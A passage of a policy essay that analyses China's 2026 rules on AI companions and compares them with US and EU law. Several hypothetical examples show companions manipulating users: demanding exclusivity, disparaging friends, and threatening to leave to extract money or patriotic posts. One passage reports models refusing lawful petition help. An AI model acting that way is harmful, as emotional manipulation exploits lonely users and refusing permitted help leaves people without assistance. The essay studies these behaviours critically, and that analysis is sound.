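None of the companies is known to have been punished for making an adult emotionally dependent. The campaign's second phase came closest to addressing dependence, but it concerned minors, and much of it dealt with recommendations and spending rather than conversation.

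Before 15 July 2026 regulators had no rule against inducing dependence in adults, so the older cases don't show that they were indifferent to it. The months since then are better evidence, and officials have still concentrated on minors and suggestive characters. But five months is a short time to find, investigate and publish a first case, especially when enforcement begins with a warning.

Sexual content is also much easier to prove than the loss of a friendship, which doesn't appear in any single message. A user can report sexual content with a screenshot, and the police already have a procedure for deciding whether text is obscene. Some cases are still unclear, such as characters in revealing clothes with tags that hint at domination, but an official can at least see what is in dispute.

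Liu Wei, who directs a human–computer interaction laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, suggested to China Newsweek that regulators judge dependence by considering four things together: the character's dialogue, the provider's business practices, usage data and the values the service encourages. Under Liu's proposal, it would count against a provider if the character insisted on an exclusive relationship, disparaged the user's real relationships, or agreed with the user's despair without trying to talk them out of it. So would records of long sessions that appear to be crowding out the user's social life.

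The best first enforcement case would be a character whose written persona tells it to discourage users from seeing friends. The persona would be evidence of the company's purpose, much like the system prompt in Alien Chat, so a regulator could apply Article 10(2) without proving that any particular friendship had ended.

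## What the rules treat as acceptable influence

AI companions all influence their users, for example by cheering them up, changing how they see a family member or reminding them to take their pills. The Measures contain no general test for acceptable influence, but individual articles forbid some kinds, encourage others and require a few. Officials, scholars and critics explain this pattern differently, and most of their explanations work well for either the ban on emotional dependence or the ban on "historical nihilism", but not for both.

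### Forbidden, encouraged and required influence

The table follows シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation of the final text.

| Treatment | Influence | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Inducing dependence that damages relationships, manipulating decisions, aiming to control users' psychology | 8(5), 8(6), 10(2) |
| Forbidden | Content that goes against official values or the party's version of history | 8(1) |
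| Allowed | A virtual partner's affection for an adult | No specific article |
| Encouraged | Cultural communication, child care, company for older people, support for particular groups | 6 |
| Required | Training data that meets the requirements of the Core Socialist Values | 11(1) |
| Required | Time reminders, encouragement to seek help, guidance for older people | 13, 15, 18 |

Suppose a 72-year-old widower talks to an AI companion every evening. It may play him an opera and ask about his knee, the kind of service Article 6 encourages. After two hours it must remind him of the time, and it may not make him so dependent that he stops answering his daughter's calls. The test is whether the provider uses his affection against his interests or his other relationships, not how strongly it influences him. Persuading him to have the knee replaced could therefore be lawful, even though it would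 change his life more than an evening of flattery.

The rules require influence in favor of official values only in a limited sense. Article 8(1) bars output that goes against these values and Article 11(1) applies them to training data, but neither requires a character to promote them. The 2022 recommendation provisions do require this of news apps. A companion could therefore discuss fishing for years without mentioning patriotism. Filtering the training data still affects the widower, but he is less likely to notice it than a reminder on his screen because he can't see which opinions the model never learned.

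In Article 6, the state also promises to support domestic algorithms, frameworks and chips, research and standards, and work on electronic signatures. The article doesn't exempt the uses it encourages from any rules, so a company that makes companions for older people has all the usual duties as well as the extra ones in Article 15. The ban on virtual relatives complicates child care. With a guardian's consent, a character may read to a five-year-old and teach her to brush her teeth, but it can't play the role of a relative, such as an aunt.

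Article 7 provides for public education about AI. Yao Rong, the education professor, suggested to the People's Daily Overseas Edition that schools let pupils build a simple AI companion and change its persona, so that they learn how a designer can produce signs of care and closeness. That lesson would help teenagers even when they use an app that doesn't comply with the Measures.

### The official reading

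According to the People's Daily Overseas Edition, the Measures give AI the role of "assisting" and "serving" people and forbid it to replace or distort real relationships. Shi Jia (2026), in *AI拟人互动新规锚定科技向善*, a commentary for the state magazine Outlook, adds that the red lines protect human agency. Put as an argument, the official reading runs:

1. People need relationships with other people in order to develop and live well.
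2. Companions designed to keep users attached can displace those relationships.
3. The same technology can support people, for example in old age.
4. The state should therefore encourage supportive uses and forbid companies to aim at replacing human ties.

Much of the text fits the reading that these services may add to a person's life but should not replace social contact. Article 10(2) forbids providers from aiming to replace social contact, and Article 6 supports caring uses. This reading also explains why adults may keep their virtual partners, since a partner can add to someone's life.

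The premise about human relationships is the weakest, because some relationships are harmful. If a woman's AI companion encourages her to leave a violent husband, it helps to end a real relationship. Article 8(5) doesn't forbid this, since honest advice is neither excessive catering nor an inducement to depend on the companion. But a provider that only counted broken relationships would misjudge her case, as would an official who assumed that a human relationship is always better than a simulated one.

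The official reading doesn't explain the ban on historical nihilism. A woman might want to talk to a companion about her grandfather, who starved in the famine of 1959 to 1961. The party acknowledges that the policies of those years were a serious mistake, so the subject isn't banned as such. A cautious provider might still train its characters to avoid it, because a conversation about who was to blame could easily depart from the party's account. If the rules aimed only at user welfare, they would encourage the companion to listen. Concern about falsehood doesn't explain the ban either, because Article 8(1) separately prohibits spreading rumours.

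### Xin Yanyan on values and procedure

Xin explains the pattern by comparing the Chinese draft with AI companion laws in New York and California. She argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and users as rational individuals, so it gives them information, intervenes when they may kill themselves, and otherwise leaves the relationship to them. In her account, Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and as part of a network of relationships, so it regulates the companion's design and involves users' families when there is a crisis. She concludes that the United States practises "procedural defence" based on individual choice, while China actively builds social values into the technology.

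In California, a provider must refer a suicidal user to a crisis service, but the user decides whether to call. In China, the provider must also contact someone who knows the user, even against the user's wishes.

In *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational people?", 2026), Xin and colleagues defend the Chinese premise, arguing that a companion can gradually weaken a user's ability to decide for himself by learning his vulnerabilities, rewarding him unpredictably and steering his choices. A notice that he is talking to AI does little to prevent this. They want regulators to look for risks as the relationship develops and to add "protective friction", deliberate obstacles to harmful use. The farewell experiments give their argument only limited support, because the manipulative replies delayed people by less than two minutes on average, far short of losing the ability to decide.

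Xin's account of the United States depends heavily on two statutes, but American courts can go further than those statutes. In the Florida case against Character.AI, the mother challenged the product's design, including a "typing" signal, scripted hesitations and characters that insisted they were human. According to Xin and colleagues, Judge Anne Conway declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and let the product liability claims proceed. The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed her ruling. Even so, a companion's human-like design is not legally neutral if a jury can consider whether it is defective.

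New state laws also weaken Xin's contrast. From 1 January 2027, Oregon and Washington will restrict certain manipulative tactics used on minors, such as reward loops and messages in which a character acts abandoned, according to Just Security. These restrictions go well beyond disclosure because they govern how a companion behaves. They don't protect adults, so the contrast still partly holds.

A deeper problem is that "social values" covers both the value of friends and family, which Article 8(5) protects, and the official list of values in Articles 8(1) and 11(1). A government could protect friendships without controlling what a model outputs about history, so the case for protecting friendships doesn't justify the official list. Xin acknowledges that people's values are diverse and can conflict, and that the balance between protection and autonomy remains unsettled. She doesn't explain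 who should choose the values when users disagree with the state.

### From content control to social harm

Singer and Sheehan give a less philosophical account, in which Chinese AI regulation has expanded to cover a broader range of risks to society. The early rules focused on how AI would affect existing controls on internet content, while the draft addressed addiction, suicide and other harms that can occur in conversations with no political content.

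Chen Zihan describes a similar expansion in three stages. First, laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information governed what AI systems need to run. Rules on recommendation, deepfakes and generated text then governed what the systems produce. The Measures now govern relationships, which a regulator can't intercept or delete as it would a video. Chen thinks this is why the law has to address a product's interaction design and service goals as well as its output.

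By 2022, Chinese regulators were already concerned with how algorithms treat individuals, so both accounts simplify the history. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 list several protections in the 2022 recommendation provisions that have little to do with public opinion. For example, companies may not use what they know of a customer's habits to charge an unreasonably different price, and they must adapt their services for older people.

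But those protections were individual clauses in rules about what the public sees, whereas the Measures exist because of emotional relationships. Other texts of spring 2026 show a similar focus. According to 段, 王 and colleagues, the Measures, the ethics review rules, the draft on digital humans and the standards for humanoid robots all address the risk that human-like design will induce people to do things. Singer and Sheehan's reading holds up well as long as "expansion" doesn't imply that content control has shrunk, because the political list grew between the draft and the final text.

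This account can cover both dependence and historical nihilism because it allows the state to have several concerns at once. For the same reason, it describes what regulators added but does not explain why they consider one kind of influence harmful and another necessary.

### Paternalism

Critics who call the rules paternalistic argue that an adult who knows her companion is software and enjoys its company can judge what is good for her. In their view, the state should restrict her choice only if it harms someone else or if somebody has deceived her, so a rule against pleasing her too much treats her as a child. Some of Doubao's users felt treated this way when their companions shut down.

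Chen takes this worry seriously and warns that the law must guard against well-intentioned overreach. Chen accepts firm bans for minors, but for adults prefers reminders, more control over the service and a guaranteed way to leave. But Chen also argues that a voluntary choice is autonomous only if the abilities used to make it are sound, so a service that wears those abilities down can't rely on the user's agreement.

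The distinction is good, but it could justify almost anything. Novels, religions and marriages also change what people want, and someone must decide when a change amounts to damage. The question of proof came up in California, where the original bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors unpredictable rewards or urging them to use the service more. According to Xin, legislators removed the clause after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction was not strong enough to justify government intervention.

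The objection is weak against some articles of the Measures. An adult can dismiss a time reminder, the right to leave gives her more control, and Article 8(5) restricts the provider while leaving her free to keep a virtual partner. Article 13 is much harder to reconcile with her autonomy, because she can't refuse the call to her emergency contact even when only her money is at risk.

### A state monopoly on influence

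A harsher criticism is that the state wants to keep the shaping of minds for itself. Its strongest version uses the text of the Measures:

1. Companies may not use emotional attachment to control people.
2. The same companies must keep their output and training data within official values, which users can't change.
3. Users have no effective protection against emotional influence that serves those values.
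4. The state therefore objects to private control of minds more than to control itself.

The third premise needs some defence, because the bans on dependence and manipulation contain no exception for approved causes or state-owned companies. Suppose a character threatens to stop loving a woman unless she posts patriotic messages. Its provider may well aim to control her psychology, a goal that Article 10(2) forbids. But Article 8(6) applies only if her decision is unreasonable and her lawful rights are harmed, and few Chinese officials would call a patriotic post unreasonable. The officials who would enforce these rules have little reason to use them to protect her.

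Cultural communication is a more likely case. A company could build a revolutionary hero who tells children about his battles, remembers their names and praises their questions. Article 6 encourages this sort of work, and Article 8(1) limits which version of history he can tell. A child who loves the character will probably accept his account more readily than a textbook's. Article 14 doesn't clearly prevent this, because the hero is neither a partner nor a relative.

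A desire for political control alone still can't explain the ban on dependence. Someone who spends every night with a virtual girlfriend isn't organising protests, so a government that cared only about control could leave him alone. It might fear a private company's influence over millions of people, which would explain the ban on manipulation, but that fear gives it little reason to require a reminder after two hours. Concern about China's falling birth rate doesn't explain the pattern either, since the Measures ban virtual partners for minors but allow them for adults old enough to marry.

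The critics have a stronger argument when they point to an inconsistency. Chen argues that replacing real people with agreeable software weakens the abilities people need for public action and deliberation, and that the state has a duty to develop those abilities in future citizens. Yet Liu and colleagues found Chinese models refusing to help with lawful petitions set in China. A government that valued public deliberation for its own sake would want a companion to help a user with her petition. The Measures protect users from companies that exploit their loneliness, but not from models that avoid their political questions.

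### The political list as standard wording

A defender of the Measures could reply that Article 8(1) reveals little about companions because Chinese internet rules routinely include such a list. Some of the text is standard. The 2023 generative AI measures have the same three general aims as the Measures: healthy development, national security and the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations. Both texts also pair development with security and innovation with law-based governance.

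The generative AI measures, which companion providers must also follow, already prohibit most of the content that Article 8(1) bans. Deleting Article 8(5), however, would remove the main rule against making adults emotionally dependent. This supports the view that the CAC wrote the Measures because of emotional relationships and added the political list in Article 8(1) largely out of habit.

The revisions suggest that habit doesn't fully explain the list of banned activities. In Huanqiu's copy of the draft, the list covered national security and ethnic unity but didn't mention subversion, terrorism, historical nihilism or the Core Socialist Values. The values appeared instead in the rule on training data and in Article 6, which encouraged providers to build an "application ecosystem" that conformed to them. The final text removed the reference to the ecosystem and added output that violates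 the values to the banned list.

The CAC may just have brought an incomplete list closer to its usual wording. The clause is equally binding on providers whether an official thought hard about it or copied it from another rule, so a character that discusses the famine is at the same risk either way.

### Industrial policy and the final text

Xinhua's commentary *恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远* (2026) compares safety to a seat belt for the industry rather than a brake. In several places, the CAC's final text relaxes the duties that cost developers most, as one would expect if industrial policy shaped it.

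| Subject | Change from the draft | Does industrial policy explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only sustained emotional interaction | Yes, because it spares most general assistants |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information | Yes, because developers keep most of their data |
| Human takeover in a crisis | Removed | Partly, though it also risked distressing users |
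| Imitating older users' relatives | Ban removed | Partly, because it opens a market |
| Virtual partners for minors | Banned outright | No |
| Political content | Longer list | No |
| Fines | Added, up to 200,000 yuan | No, but they are small |

The change on training data is the best evidence. In February 2026, two months before the final text appeared, Singer and Sheehan called the consent rule a prime candidate for softening or removal because it would damage China's competitiveness in AI. They based this on a three-year trend towards simpler compliance. Their correct prediction is more persuasive than an explanation devised afterwards, though privacy lawyers could also have argued that the draft was needlessly broad.

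Article 6 changed in the same direction. The draft encouraged new uses only if providers had fully demonstrated that those uses were safe and reliable. The final text drops that condition, adds child care and support for particular groups, and promises help for domestic chips. Chips have no bearing on users' emotional attachment to a character, so that provision is hard to explain except as industrial policy. Article 3 also lost a phrase about preventing "abuse and loss of control".

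The CAC had softened a draft before. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) describes how the final generative AI measures added articles promoting innovation and dropped the draft's proposed fines. In 2026 the CAC instead added fines, but they are so small that they are only weak evidence against reading the rules as industrial policy. The ban on virtual partners for minors is stronger evidence, because it excludes a whole group of customers.

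The government seems to have compromised where the draft threatened AI model development but held firm on children and political content. Industrial policy explains how much the rules cost companies better than it explains which influences the rules forbid.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026 and New York's companion law since 5 November 2025. This account of both laws follows Xin and colleagues, except for the New York fine, which comes from Xin's earlier paper. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques in all kinds of AI systems since 2 February 2025.

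| Law | Trigger | Required behaviour | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | Sustained emotional interaction offered to the public | Avoid inducing dependence, remind users of the time, let them leave, contact someone in a crisis, respect official values | The CAC and other government departments |
| California's SB 243 | A companion chatbot, with extra duties for known minors | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person could be misled, refer suicidal users to crisis services, limit sexual content for minors | Injured users, through lawsuits |
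| New York's companion law | A companion for personal use in the state | Disclose the AI at the start and at least every three hours, refer suicidal users to crisis services | The state attorney general |
| EU ban on manipulation | A manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts a decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Don't supply or use such a system | National authorities |

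California's three-hour reminders apply only to users known to be minors and must also suggest a break. Companies there have to publish their crisis procedures and, from July 2027, report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A person who has suffered actual harm can sue for an injunction and for their damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York can fine a company up to $15,000 a day, half the highest fine in the Chinese Measures, and puts the money into a suicide prevention fund.

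The EU ban resembles Article 8(6) more than any provision in the two American laws does. Both protect adults, and both concern a bad decision as well as harm. The EU provision also covers techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, so an authority can act before anyone is harmed. It applies whether distorting people's behaviour was the company's aim or only the effect. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

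Suppose an AI companion persuades a man to spend his savings on gifts for it by threatening to disappear. The EU ban and China's Article 8(6) would probably both apply. California and New York's companion laws wouldn't forbid this if the app disclosed that it was an AI, though he might sue under general consumer law. If the companion instead made him so dependent that he stopped seeing his friends, Article 8(5) would fit best. To apply the ban, an EU authority would have to identify a distorted decision and show significant harm, perhaps to his mental health.

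### Political theory and legal machinery

New York and California have similar views of the user and the same federal constitution, yet New York relies on its attorney general for enforcement and California relies on lawsuits. New York's bill also allowed private lawsuits until legislators, concerned about excessive litigation, gave enforcement to the attorney general. The choice of enforcer can therefore vary without any difference in political theory. So can the interval between reminders, since individualism doesn't require three hours instead of two. Singer and Sheehan point out that Chinese policymakers follow American rules closely and adapt the parts they find useful.

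China also relies on assessments before launch in large part because of its legal system. The CAC already had algorithm filing, provincial offices and app stores used to checking documents, all of which the Measures could use. American states can more easily rely on courts and lawyers who are used to claims over harmful products. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harms to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger threats. Dependence could fit both categories, since it develops in one person's life but may come from a design that millions use.

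The absence of an American ban on inducing dependence in adults is harder to classify. Xin points to court decisions that protect computer code and platforms' selection of content as speech, which make it risky for a state to regulate how a chatbot talks. These protections are a legal obstacle, but they also reflect a political theory about what governments may do to speech. Lobbying had a separate effect in California, where a bill lost its requirement for independent audits, which would not have restricted anyone's speech, after business groups objected to the cost.

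The EU is a useful check on Xin's contrast because it forbids manipulating adults but doesn't require models to uphold an official list of values. A government can therefore decide that disclosure isn't enough without having China's political system. Just Security makes a similar argument to American readers. It urges federal rules that treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age, but advises against copying China's approach.

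The requirement to uphold official values comes most directly from political theory. It would still not resemble California's law if courts enforced it through lawsuits over historical nihilism, because they would be enforcing the state's view of history. The duty to contact a relative also reflects a different view of the user, but that view is less distinctively Chinese. Just Security reports that OpenAI may also notify a linked parent or guardian when a teenager is in acute distress.
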